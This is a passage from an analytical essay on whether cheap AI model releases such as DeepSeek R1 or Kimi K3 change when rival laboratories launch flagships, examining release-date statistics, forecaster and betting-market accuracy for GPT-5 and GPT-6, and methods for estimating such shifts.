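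Three of the four measures showed an acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit those three best. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions laboratories haven't trained them for.

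The researchers also checked whether the acceleration came only from laboratories releasing models more often. A company that releases ten small updates instead of two large ones can seem to progress faster, because the public sees each improvement sooner. The researchers drew straight lines between successive records to remove this effect, and their main conclusions didn't change.

Reasoning models also help explain why releases are closer together, since a laboratory can improve them through more reinforcement learning without repeating pre-training.

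The explanation isn't perfect. Epoch AI's earlier estimate dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, though with so few record-setting models that date could easily be off by some months. Laboratories also began using more computing power to run models around the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself.

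Growth in computing power better explains why progress continued than why it accelerated. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But computing power was already growing quickly while GPT-4 held its long lead. That growth would have had to speed up around 2024 to explain the acceleration by itself, although a larger supply does let a laboratory work on several models at once.

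Smaller steps between records account for a good part of the shorter intervals. From o1 to Fable 5, each new record was 1.8 points higher than the last on average. If the record rises 14 points a year in steps of that size, a new record will come about every 47 days, even if no laboratory is working faster.

The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's generations. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4. If Astra was on Epoch AI's trend line at release, it scored about 165, or 15 points more than GPT-5. At 14 points a year, another 24-point step would have taken about 613 days. OpenAI's interval shrank by 485 days, so faster progress would explain about 264 of those days and the smaller step about 221. The split is rough because a record model released on the same day as Astra could plausibly have scored anywhere from 162 to 171.

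AI systems that help with research could become a more important cause of faster flagship releases. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month in October 2026. That growth is too recent to explain an acceleration in 2024, but it could explain a faster pace from late 2026 onwards. Anyone who studies a cheap model released in 2027 will have to separate the model's effect on rivals' releases from the effect of these research tools.

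Competition between the leading laboratories probably matters too, but those laboratories mostly sell expensive models. Epoch AI found that every record since 2023 has come from an American company, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. A laboratory that loses first place on the index has therefore lost it to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Cheap models can still put pressure on its sales, but the pace of records gives little reason to think they are the main cause.

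### How often would a flagship follow by chance?

If we treat release dates as random, we can estimate how often a flagship would closely follow a cheap model by coincidence.

The 11 record dates up to August 2026 become 13 if Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both released in the first three days of September, also set records. There are 610 days between 1 January 2025 and 3 September 2026, so a record fell every 47 days on average. If records fall at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the *t* days after any given date is

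1 − e^(−*t*/47)

For 8 days, this is about 16%. With only the 11 dates up to August, it would be about 13%.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days after Moonshot's Kimi K3, so a 16% chance may seem to suggest that Anthropic was reacting. But Opus 5 did not set a record on this index. It scored 161.6, while Fable 5 had already reached 162.5. People saw Opus 5 as a response because it was a major new model from a leading laboratory, so the calculation should include all such models:

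| What counts as a flagship | Dates | One every | Chance within 8 days | Chance within 23 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record scores only | 13 | 47 days | 16% | 39% |
| New top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 23 | 27 days | 26% | 58% |
| The same, plus xAI and Meta | 32 | 19 days | 34% | 70% |

The lower two rows leave out small models and minor variants, though someone else might classify a few models differently. Under the middle definition, a flagship would come out within 8 days after a randomly chosen date about a quarter of the time, and within 23 days, the gap between Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, more than half the time.

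A coincidence is even more likely when we look at several episodes. If we picked four dates at random, the chance that a flagship would follow at least one of them within 8 days is 1 − 0.74⁴, or about 70%. People also tend to remember the times a flagship quickly followed a cheap model and forget the times it didn't, so even a striking set of examples may be weak evidence.

The 26% is not the probability that Opus 5's timing was a coincidence. To estimate that, we also need to know how likely a reaction was in the first place. Suppose we thought, before looking at the dates, that there was a 20% chance that K3 would make a rival release a flagship within 8 days. If there was no reaction, a flagship would still appear in that time 26% of the time. After seeing one appear, the probability of a reaction rises to

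0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.26) ≈ 49%

The short gap is therefore some evidence of a reaction, but a reaction is still only about as likely as not. Someone who initially thought a reaction was 5% likely would raise that to about 17%. Even if Anthropic did react, it may have moved the launch by only one day.

These figures depend on assumptions that are only partly true. The formula assumes that flagships arrive at a constant rate, but they came more often in 2026 than in 2025. It assumes that one release doesn't affect the chance of another, although a lab that has just launched a flagship is unlikely to launch another the next day. It also assumes that the developer of the cheap model chose its release date without regard to anyone else's plans, and that we decided what counts as a flagship before seeing what followed.

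We can test the first two assumptions by counting days instead of using the formula. Under the middle definition, 161 of the 610 possible starting dates had a flagship release within the next 8 days. That is 26%, the same as the formula's result, so the assumptions have little effect on the average, though they can still matter a lot for a particular date.

Anthropic's three top models before Opus 5 came 70, 42 and 12 days after their predecessors, an average of 41 days. Opus 5 came 45 days after Fable 5, which is close to that average. Anthropic would probably have been about to release something in late July even if Moonshot hadn't released K3.

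### A fairer comparison

A better test is to measure the time from every cheap model's release, including the forgotten ones, to a rival's next flagship, and compare it with the time from randomly chosen dates. If rivals react by releasing flagships early, the time should be shorter after cheap releases.

One way to avoid choosing convenient examples is to take every open-weight model that scored higher than all earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI's data contain 11 of these between January 2025 and August 2026, from R1 to K3. The next top model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google followed after these numbers of days:

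3, 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 16, 23, 45 and 69

Three of the 11 gaps (27%) were 8 days or shorter, almost the same share as after a random date. But the median gap was 10 days, compared with 18 after a random date. This gives some support to the idea that flagships follow cheap models unusually soon, but it could easily be chance, because 11 random dates would produce a median of 10 days or less about one time in ten.

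The comparison is also crude. Most of these open-weight models were well behind the frontier, K3 wasn't especially cheap, and the list leaves out cheap closed models such as Grok 4.5.

Even if the shorter gaps are real, they may not mean that rivals reacted. The developer of a cheap model has reason to launch just before an expected flagship, because its model will look less impressive afterwards. This may explain the shortest gap on the list, the three days between Moonshot's release of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5. OpenAI could hardly have prepared a launch in three days, but Moonshot could have guessed that one was coming, since OpenAI had released a major model in each of the previous two months.

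Releases can also cluster around conferences and holidays. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash at its annual developer conference in May 2026. That February, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba all released models in the week before Lunar New Year. None of the three leading American laboratories released a new top model between 11 December 2025 and 5 February 2026, so a long gap would have followed a cheap model launched just before Christmas, regardless of its effect on rivals.

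Even the day of the week matters. Of the 23 dates in the middle row of the table, 13 were Thursdays and none fell on a weekend. An 8-day period contains two Thursdays if it starts the day after a Wednesday launch, but only one if the launch was on any other day.

The random dates should therefore resemble the dates of the cheap releases. For a cheap model launched on a Tuesday in late January, a researcher could use other Tuesdays from the same few weeks, excluding those close to another cheap release. Comparing dates from the same period also accounts for the faster rate of releases in 2026.

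It is harder to account for laboratories reacting to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February 2026, nine days after Moonshot released Kimi K2.5. If one company moved its launch to match the other's, it would be wrong to count both as reactions to Moonshot. A researcher could treat launches within a few days of each other as one event and estimate, for each laboratory, how the chance of a release depends on the time since its last one. A cheap model would then count as a likely cause only if a laboratory released its flagship sooner than expected from its own recent pace and its closest rivals' launches.

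## How well have forecasters predicted flagship release dates?

Forecasters were wrong about flagship release dates by six months or more when the release was at least ten months away, and came within a week only when it was imminent. More than a thousand people predicted when GPT-5 would appear, and others bet on GPT-6. If such predictions were usually right to within a few days, they could substitute for a laboratory's secret release plan. One made just before R1 could then tell us roughly when OpenAI would have released its next flagship without R1.

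Some of the predictions come from Metaculus, where volunteers estimate how likely each release date is and the site combines their estimates. The others come from Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if a model is released by a certain date. Manifold mostly uses play money, while Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. If a contract that pays $1 costs 59 cents, traders put the chance of a release by that date at about 59%.

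### Too early for GPT-5, too late for GPT-6

The table compares Metaculus forecasts with actual release dates. The middle half of each forecast runs from the date by which forecasters thought release was 25% likely to the date by which they thought it was 75% likely.

| Model | Forecast made | Median | Middle half | Median compared with release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | summer 2021 | 21 August 2022 | – | 205 days early |
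| GPT-5 | end of 2023 | 25 August 2024 | 18 May 2024 to 10 February 2025 | 347 days early |
| GPT-5 | end of 2023 | 22 January 2025 | 15 June 2024 to 30 August 2025 | 197 days early |
| GPT-5 | December 2024 or March 2025 | 5 July 2025 | 1 May to 30 September 2025 | 33 days early |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 14 August 2025 | 30 July to 12 September 2025 | 7 days late |
| GPT-6 | September 2025 | 6 May 2027 | 11 November 2026 to 29 January 2028 | 245 days late |
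| GPT-6 | October 2025 | 9 March 2027 | 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027 | 187 days late |
| GPT-6 | November 2025 | 27 May 2027 | 27 October 2026 to 16 November 2027 | 266 days late |

Only 37 people answered the Metaculus question behind the GPT-4 forecast, *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (Barnett, 2021). Metaculus resolved the question as "ambiguous" on 1 January 2023, ten weeks before GPT-4 came out.

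The two forecasts from the end of 2023 come from conditional questions, which ask for a date depending on whether another event happens. In Metaculus' *When will GPT5 be announced?* (2023), that event was an attempted deepfake in major news, and in a second Metaculus version it was legislation limiting language models. Such legislation might delay GPT-5, but a deepfake would be very weak evidence about OpenAI's schedule. The medians still differ by 150 days, which suggests that forecasters had little idea of the date or that the answer depended heavily on who replied.

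Traders on Manifold were also too optimistic at first. In September 2024, they put the chance of a GPT-5 release before March 2025 at 62%, according to Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?* Their estimate fell to 28% by late November and 15% by mid-December.

Some of that decline simply reflects time passing without a release. In September, traders gave a 16% chance of a release before December. If OpenAI released nothing by then and traders learned nothing else, the chance of a release before March should have fallen to

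(62 − 16) / (100 − 16) ≈ 55%

It fell to about half that, so something else had changed forecasters' minds, perhaps the reports that OpenAI's next big model was behind schedule. This all happened before DeepSeek released R1, so someone who compared the forecasts of September 2024 with those of the following spring could easily attribute the change to DeepSeek by mistake.

The forecast that might be most useful for judging R1's effect is hard to date. In Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023), 996 people gave a median of 5 July 2025. One index dates this forecast to 22 December 2024, a month before R1, and another dates the same text to 12 March 2025, seven weeks after it. No copy from late January or February 2025 has turned up, so we can't tell whether R1 moved the median. Even copies from before and after R1's release might not settle this, because Altman published his roadmap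 for GPT-5 only 23 days after R1, and that could also have moved the median.

The middle half of that forecast spans 152 days. R1 probably brought o3-mini's release forward by no more than seven days, so even a good forecast of this kind would be far too imprecise to reveal a similar shift in GPT-5's release from the date alone.

Forecasters also struggled when OpenAI hinted at the timing. On 11 April 2025, a week after Altman said GPT-5 was a few months away, traders on Manifold's *When will GPT 5 be released?* gave May a 29% chance, June 19%, July 15% and August 10%. About a month earlier, one trader had been willing to bet on May at up to 60%. By 12 July, Manifold traders gave a 24% chance of release before August and 75% before September, implying about an even chance of August. GPT-5 came out on 7 August.

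Metaculus' last forecast was only a week off, but it still gave a 25% chance that GPT-5 would come out by 30 July, a date that had already passed by the time of the release. Some forecasters had probably stopped updating their answers. The forecast earned a score of 7.0, where zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the permitted dates. Metaculus averages this score over the life of a question, so for much of the question's two and a half years, the crowd can't have done much better than an even spread.

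Other final forecasts look more accurate than they should. In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025), 393 forecasters ended at 99.9%, but the question wasn't settled until the day after OpenAI launched the model, so the final forecast may reflect news of the launch.

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, much earlier than Metaculus forecasters expected. The rollout came before the middle 50% range of dates in all three of their forecasts, and 23 days before the earliest of those ranges began. This wasn't a terrible failure, since events with a chance of just under 25% happen fairly often. The three forecasts also came from the same question, so they don't count as separate tests.

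The question *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025) also had very few forecasters, with 15 in September 2025, 16 in October and 17 in November. The median moved 58 days earlier from September to October, then 79 days later from October to November. One new forecast, or a few people changing their minds, could have caused either move. If a cheap model had come out between two readings, readers could easily have mistaken the change for a reaction to it.

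A simple baseline is to predict that each generation will take as long as the one before. For GPT-5, this gives 28 December 2025, which is 143 days after the actual release but closer than either forecast from the end of 2023. For GPT-6, it gives 1 January 2028, which is 485 days after the actual release and much less accurate than the Metaculus forecast. Forecasters seem to have expected GPT-6 sooner than the previous gap suggested, but still later than it was released.

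OpenAI's choice of model names may explain much of the error. If it had released o1 as GPT-5 in December 2024, the later of the two medians from 2023 would have been only weeks off, and the traders who bet on a release before March 2025 would have won. Those traders may have judged OpenAI's progress quite well.

### A rival that makes the date later

Metaculus lets users list "key factors" that could change a forecast. The GPT-5 question, written by H559 (2023), lists only one, a breakout by another language model, such as Gemini or Claude. Users marked this factor's impact as "later", and the factor has 28 votes.

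This could be right, though observers usually expect the opposite. A very successful rival could raise the standard that GPT-5 had to meet, as R1 may have done for Llama 4. OpenAI might also respond with a smaller model under another name and save the GPT-5 name for later. It may have done something similar when it brought back o3 in April 2025.

We can learn very little from the 28 votes about the size of such a delay, because someone could vote "later" whether they expected a long delay or a short one. To include the delay in a forecast, a forecaster would need to estimate the chance of a breakout and how long it would delay GPT-5. If a breakout had a 50% chance of happening and would delay GPT-5 by 30 days, the expected delay would be 15 days. If it would delay GPT-5 by only 4 days, the expected delay would be 2 days.

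The voters were also self-selected, and they made up at most 2.3% of the question's 1,200 or so forecasters. They could vote without changing their forecasts, and some may have voted after GPT-5 came out. The examples they saw, Gemini and Claude, were strong competitors but not especially cheap. The factor is a reason to take delays seriously, but it doesn't show how long a model like R1 would delay a flagship, or even that most forecasters expected it to cause a delay.

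### What counts as a release?

Each site has to decide which model counts and who must be able to use it. The rules differ enough to change the answer:

| Question | Which model counts | Who must have access |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, GPT-5 by month | GPT-5, or a model that OpenAI clearly identifies as the expected one | the public, free or at a reasonable price |
| Manifold, GPT-6 before June 2026 | a model that OpenAI's staff consistently call GPT-6 | at least some paying customers |
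| Polymarket, GPT-6 | GPT-6, or a recognised successor to GPT-5 | the public, including through an open beta or waiting list |
| Kalshi, GPT-6 | a model called GPT-6 or higher | the public, even if only on an expensive plan |

Traders noticed early that it was unclear what would count as GPT-5. In September 2024, one asked whether o1-preview did. Another asked what would happen if OpenAI called its next model GPT-Orion. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?* went further than most questions by covering partial launches. If OpenAI was still restricting access at the deadline, the launch counted only if most existing paying accounts could use the model in at least four of the listed countries.

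The markets' definitions of a release mattered on 3 September, when only a limited set of organisations got Astra at first. Willison (2026) wrote that day that he would say more once he had access. Access for some customers would have counted as a release under the rule in Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st, 2026?*. Polymarket's rule, reproduced in Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*, excludes closed betas and other private access, so the release date under that rule could be some days later.

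On 2 September, Polymarket traders put the chance of Astra's release by 3 September at 85.5%. Astra did launch by then, but traders who bet on it could still have lost under the site's rules. It is also unclear whether Metaculus used 3 September or a later date of general access to settle its GPT-6 question. The gap between those dates is small compared with a six-month forecasting error, but it could be as large as the shift in release date that a rival causes.

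GPT-5's announcement and public release coincided. lbiii (2024) asked about public access in *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?*, and H559 asked about the announcement. Metaculus resolved both questions at the same time on 7 August. The median forecast for public access was 12 August, two days before the median for the announcement, although OpenAI could hardly have given the public a model it hadn't announced. The access question had 113 forecasters, about a tenth as many as the announcement question, so the two groups may have disagreed.

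### Betting on Astra

The betting markets of 2026 had much more recent information than the Metaculus forecasts of autumn 2025. They did well on the date in the final days, but earlier prices moved around a lot:

| Date in 2026 | Astra by 15 September | Astra by 30 September | GPT-6 by 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| late April | – | – | 69% |
| July | – | – | about 78% |
| mid-August | 40% | 78% | – |
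| 19 August | 59% | 72% | – |
| about 25 August | – | – | 43% |
| 2 September | 98% | 98–99% | 87–89% |

Orrery recorded that the April price had just fallen by 14 points. The fall came at about the time OpenAI released GPT-5.5. A new flagship can make GPT-6 seem further away if it includes improvements that might otherwise have justified the GPT-6 name. This can mislead anyone using these prices to study competition. If a cheap rival led OpenAI to release GPT-5.5 sooner, the odds of GPT-6 by September could fall, which would look like a delay.

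Traders on Manifold had sensibly doubted that GPT-6 would meet an earlier deadline. In March they gave it a 14% chance of appearing before June, in May they gave it a 9% chance, and it didn't appear by then.

About a week after OpenAI's safety announcement of 7 August, traders still gave Astra a 78% chance of release by the end of September, according to Polymarket's *OpenAI's Astra released by…?* (2026). On 19 August, the day after OpenAI disclosed its training pause, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世* (2026) that the chance of release by 15 September had risen to 59%, while the chance by the end of that month had slipped to 72%. It also reported odds of about 39% on another site, Myriad, for the week of 31 August to 6 September, when Astra launched. But its account of Myriad's odds is muddled, because it also calls 30 September the most likely deadline, at 31%.

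Small changes in these prices may not mean much. By mid-August, people had traded only about $13,000 on Astra's release by 15 September, so a few traders could have moved the price considerably. The GPT-6 contract for 30 September had attracted 202 traders and $10,000 by June, according to the data site Struct. Markets on later models could have even less trading. Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* showed a 74% chance of release by the end of December after only $1 of trading, which is almost no evidence of what people believed.

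The final week separates uncertainty about the date from uncertainty about the name. OpenAI had been calling the model Astra, and The Information had reported on 31 July that the company hadn't decided whether to call it GPT-6. Hari (2026), in *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*, compared two contracts on Kalshi. One paid out if OpenAI released Astra under any name, and the other only if it released a model called GPT-6 or higher. If Astra was the only model that could carry the name in time, then

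P(GPT-6 by 30 September) = P(Astra by 30 September) × P(Astra is called GPT-6)

Prices of 88 and 98.5 cents implied about an 89% chance that Astra would be called GPT-6. Most of the remaining doubt about GPT-6's release date came from uncertainty over whether OpenAI would give Astra that name.

Hari also gave the question to six AI models, along with the contract rules and the public record but not the prices. Their median forecast was an 83.5% chance of an Astra release before October, but they gave only a 39% chance that it would be named GPT-6. Their answers cited OpenAI's use of point numbers for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and the absence of "GPT-6" from its posts about Astra. The next day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The traders had put the chance of that name at 89%, so their squared error was (1 − 0.89)², or about 0.01, compared with (1 − 0.39)², or about 0.37, for the AI models. The traders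 clearly did better, but one name is a very small test.

On 2 September, the contract on GPT-6 being released before October traded at 61 cents at 4 a.m. and fell as low as 17 cents by 11 a.m. It then jumped to between 83 and 85 cents shortly before 12:30 p.m. The contract on Astra's release stayed at 93 cents or more all day. OpenAI published nothing that day, and Hari found no statement that could explain the jump.

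A leak would explain the price jump well, since OpenAI must have chosen the name by then and some people outside the company probably knew it. An earlier leak had been right about the timing. On 29 August, the site TestingCatalog and several accounts on X reported wider internal testing of a new model, amid unsourced talk of a launch in the first week of September. But traders could also have pushed the price up by copying each other. The number of outstanding contracts fell during the jump, so some buyers were closing earlier bets against the name rather than entering the market with new information.

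If a rival had released a cheap model that morning, the price of a contract on GPT-6 being released before October would have risen by more than 60 points within hours. That rise would have looked like overwhelming evidence that traders expected OpenAI to hurry, even though the price of the contract on Astra's release had barely moved.

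## How could one estimate the shift caused by the next cheap model?

When the next cheap model appears, nobody will be able to observe the release dates that rivals would otherwise have chosen. A forecaster can still estimate the shift for a particular flagship in four steps:

1. Estimate when the flagship would come out without the cheap model, as a range of dates with probabilities.
2. Find out which stage of development the flagship has reached.
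3. List the ways the cheap model could change the date, such as an early launch, a copied method or a redesign. Estimate how likely each one is and how many days it would add or save.
4. Multiply each probability by its number of days and add up the results.

The first step should be to estimate when the laboratory would have launched its flagship without the cheap model, using only what people knew before the cheap model came out, such as the laboratory's recent intervals between launches, its own statements and prices on betting markets. That launch date also limits how much earlier the laboratory can launch. If a finished flagship is equally likely to launch on any of the next 40 days, trying to launch it ten days early would save only about nine days on average, because a launch that is four days away can't happen ten days sooner.

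For the second step, a forum user works through an example in *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative?*, a post about Anthropic's early-2024 flagship. If OpenAI responded by releasing its next model three months earlier, the time would have to come from pre-training, post-training, product testing or red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. OpenAI needed to beat Claude 3, so it was unlikely to cut training short, which leaves testing and red-teaming. The forum user thought an earlier release was unlikely, partly because OpenAI had launched GPT-4 on Pi Day (14 March), which doesn't suggest a company in a hurry. This is weak evidence, since a company in a hurry can still pick a memorable date, but it is sensible to ask where the saved time would come from.

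The third step takes the most guesswork, partly because the next cheap model may be cheap for different reasons than R1 was. In January 2026, OpenAI called the US–China AI race "complex and challenging to forecast" and said another "seismic shock" could be coming, possibly from hardware, according to The Star's *OpenAI expects another ‘seismic shock’ from China*. If DeepSeek's next model were cheap because it ran on cheap Chinese chips, an American laboratory that uses Nvidia chips might find little in it to copy, so a forecaster should give copying a low probability.

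Price pressure is also hard to estimate. The median forecaster in the AI Digest's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI puts the actual figure at $30.4 billion. If a cheap rival had taken a tenth of that revenue, the loss would have been about $3 billion, much less than the forecast's $14 billion error.

### When the likeliest change and the average differ

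Suppose a cheap model has a 30% chance of making a laboratory launch its flagship 10 days early and a 10% chance of making it redesign the flagship, which takes 60 days. Otherwise nothing changes. These inputs are invented, but the sizes are plausible. The expected shift is

0.3 × (−10) + 0.1 × 60 + 0.6 × 0 = +3 days

The laboratory is three times as likely to launch the flagship early as late, but a redesign delays the launch by six times as many days as an early launch saves. On average, the cheap model therefore delays the flagship by three days. Someone who considered only whether an early or a late launch was more likely would get the direction of the average shift wrong.

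The sign changes easily:

| Early launch | Redesign | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance, 10 days | 10% chance, 60 days | 3 days later |
| 60% chance, 10 days | 10% chance, 60 days | none |
| 30% chance, 20 days | 10% chance, 60 days | none |
| 30% chance, 10 days | 5% chance, 60 days | none |
| 30% chance, 10 days | 10% chance, 20 days | 1 day earlier |
| 30% chance, 10 days | 1% chance, 60 days | 2.4 days earlier |

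A forecaster who isn't sure whether the chance of a redesign is 1% or 10% can't tell whether the cheap model will bring the flagship forward or delay it, and few people could defend either number with much confidence.

The expected delay can also nearly disappear if the laboratory might copy a method from the cheap model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model contains a new method that would save 55 days, and a 25% chance that the laboratory would use such a method to finish sooner instead of building a better model. Copying then saves an average of 0.2 × 0.25 × 55 = 2.75 days, which reduces the expected delay from 3 days to almost zero.

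Knowing the flagship's stage helps more than refining any of these numbers. Suppose the forecaster thinks the flagship is equally likely to be in final testing or halfway through pre-training. In testing, there is a 60% chance of a 10-day early launch and no chance of a redesign. In pre-training, there is a 20% chance of a 60-day redesign and no chance of an early launch. Averaging the two cases gives the original 30% chance of an early launch and 10% chance of a redesign, and so the original expected delay of 3 days. But a forecaster who learns the stage would expect the launch to come 6 days earlier if the flagship is in testing, or 12 days later if it is in pre-training.

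### How many releases would it take?

A researcher could avoid guessing these inputs by comparing the release dates of past flagships with forecasts that people made before a cheap rival appeared. If cheap models bring flagships forward by two weeks, flagships should come out two weeks ahead of those forecasts on average. But individual forecasts are so imprecise that detecting a two-week shift would take a very large number of them.

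For example, the Metaculus forecast for GPT-5 had an interquartile range of 152 days. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, this range is 1.349 times the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely the errors spread. The standard deviation is therefore about 113 days. Averaging *n* independent errors reduces the uncertainty to a standard error of 113/√*n* days. Researchers often want an effect to be at least two standard errors from zero before they take it seriously. For a shift of 14 days, that requires

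*n* = (2 × 113 / 14)² ≈ 260 releases

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released 23 top models in the 610 days to early September 2026. At that rate, 260 releases would take about 19 years, even if each followed a cheap model and had a suitable forecast.

Researchers who study how AI releases affect financial markets have collected far fewer releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses 29 from five developers, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) uses 47, of which 23 are open models. The shift would have to be at least 42 days to reach two standard errors with 29 releases, and at least 33 days with 47. Both lists also include DeepSeek's models, which here would often be the cause of a shift rather than flagships whose release dates moved.

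The figure of 260 releases is optimistic, partly because if the true shift equals two standard errors, the estimate will fall short of that threshold about half the time by chance. A researcher would need about 520 releases for an 80% chance of reaching it.

Large errors are also more common than a normal distribution implies. Metaculus forecasters gave a 4.3% chance that OpenAI would announce GPT-5 after 15 May 2026, 314 days after their median date. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 113 days gives about 0.3%. Matching the forecasters' 4.3% would require a standard deviation of 183 days, and the study would then need about 680 releases.

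Releases are also not independent. Tech Brew (2026) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex less than an hour after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6. If every release came in a pair like this, and the forecast errors within each pair had a correlation of 0.5, the 260 would rise to 390.

Forecasters can also be wrong in the same direction for years. They expected GPT-5 too soon and GPT-6 too late, so the average error after cheap releases might only reflect their general optimism or pessimism. To remove this bias, a researcher would compare flagships that followed a cheap model with flagships that didn't. This would take about 1,040 releases, 520 in each group.

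### What a laboratory's own plans would add

A laboratory knows much more than outsiders about when it will launch its next flagship. The number of releases needed falls with the square of the typical error, so better forecasts would help enormously:

| Standard deviation of the error | Releases needed to detect a 14-day shift |
|---|---|
| 113 days | about 260 |
| 60 days | about 73 |
| 30 days | about 18 |
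| 20 days | about 8 |

If a laboratory's planned release dates were typically wrong by 20 days but right on average, eight releases could be enough to detect a 14-day shift. The dates probably aren't right on average, because plans slip. If flagships usually came out 25 days late, but only 11 days late when a cheap rival had appeared, a researcher would need about 33 releases to detect the 14-day difference, half of them with no cheap rival.

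The plan must also predate the rival's release, and preferably any rumours of it. A laboratory could solve part of this problem by giving an outside evaluator each model's stage and planned release date every month, and letting the evaluator publish them a year later. This would reveal little to competitors and prevent the laboratory from choosing afterwards which plan to show.

Public forecasts become more precise shortly before a launch, but that doesn't help much. By August 2025, the interquartile range of the GPT-5 forecast had shrunk to 44 days, which would reduce the 260 releases to about 22. But GPT-5 was then only days from release, so no rival could have made it come out two weeks earlier.

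### Watching the daily chance of a release

A hazard model avoids the need for a forecast of each flagship's date. Medical researchers use such models to study how long patients survive. Here the hazard is the chance that a laboratory releases its flagship today, given that it hasn't already done so. A simple version is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(β*x*(*t*))

where *h*₀ is the laboratory's usual daily chance on day *t*, which should rise as its last launch recedes. The variable *x* equals 1 during a chosen period after a rival's launch, such as 14 days, and 0 otherwise. If e^β is 1.5, the daily chance is 50% higher than usual during that period. If it is below 1, the laboratory is less likely than usual to launch. A researcher could include separate terms for cheap and expensive rivals, to check whether laboratories react to a low price or simply to a strong model.

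The 23 launches by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google average one per company about every 80 days. If the daily chance of a launch were constant, each company would have a 16% chance of launching in any 14-day period. A 50% higher daily chance would raise this to 23%.

That change would bring the expected launch forward by about six days. Most of this comes from the extra 7% of cases in which the company launches within the 14 days. If the daily chance were constant, those launches would otherwise have been another 80 days away on average. That is unrealistic, because a company can only bring forward a model that is nearly ready. If those launches would otherwise have happened ten days later, the expected shift would be about one day. A researcher could therefore measure the rise in the daily chance correctly and still get the number of days badly wrong.

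A hazard model needs fewer releases than a comparison with forecasts, but still more than we have. If *a* launches fall in the periods after cheap releases and *b* fall at other times, the standard error of β is roughly

√(1/*a* + 1/*b*)

Eleven open-weight models set a new record for open models between January 2025 and August 2026. The 14-day periods after their releases would cover at most a quarter of that time. At that coverage, a 50% rise in the daily chance of a flagship launch during those periods would reach two standard errors after about 110 flagship launches, or eight years at the recent rate. A doubling would need about 35 launches, or about two and a half years. Both estimates assume that the usual daily chance stays predictable and that cheap models don't tend to come out just when a flagship is due.

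### Asking forecasters about both possibilities

Forecasters could also estimate the effect before a cheap model comes out by answering two conditional questions. For example, they could predict when OpenAI will release its next flagship if DeepSeek releases a new model by 31 March, and when OpenAI will do so if DeepSeek doesn't. The difference between the answers looks like an estimate of the shift. A betting market would refund bets on the question whose condition wasn't met.

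But even perfect answers could give the wrong shift. The blogger Dynomight points out in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that conditional markets provide only conditional probabilities, which don't imply causation any more than correlations do. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay about using prediction markets to make decisions, explains that if there is a 90% chance of A given B, someone who observes B should expect A, but can't infer from this how likely A would be if someone deliberately made B happen.

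Suppose AI progress next year is equally likely to be fast or slow. In a fast year, DeepSeek has an 80% chance of releasing a model by March, and OpenAI releases its flagship after 100 days. In a slow year, DeepSeek has a 20% chance, and OpenAI takes 160 days. OpenAI pays no attention to DeepSeek in either case. The correct conditional forecasts are

- with a DeepSeek release, 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 160 = 112 days
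- without one, 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 160 = 148 days

The forecasts differ by 36 days even though DeepSeek has no effect, because a DeepSeek release is a sign that the year is probably fast. Conversely, if DeepSeek tended to release models when American laboratories were having trouble, its releases could seem to delay their flagships.

Randomly choosing whether DeepSeek releases its model would remove the problem, but no company would agree to that. The next best option is to hold the common causes fixed. In the example, asking separate pairs of questions for fast and slow years would correctly give a difference of zero in both. For a real flagship, a question could specify that pre-training has finished, or compare a DeepSeek release in early March with one in late March. This helps only if the question writers know the common causes.

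Even without this problem, market prices can point to an earlier release when the expected date has moved later. A contract that pays $1 if the flagship comes out by its original median date would cost 50 cents before the cheap model appears. With the earlier inputs of a 30% chance of a 10-day early launch and a 10% chance of a 60-day delay, the expected date moves three days later, but the new fair price depends on how uncertain the date was. The price falls to 49 cents if the standard deviation was 113 days, but rises to 55 cents if it was 10 days. It can rise because the contract pays nothing after the deadline, however late the flagship is.

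### Did Anthropic shorten timelines by three to five months?

Published estimates of a competitor's effect are rare, and one of the boldest concerns Anthropic. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky (2023) discussed how a careful AI company could reduce the risks from AI. A commenter objected that such a company also makes its competitors hurry. He guessed that over about nine months, Anthropic's existence had cut three to five months from the time until AI transforms the world.

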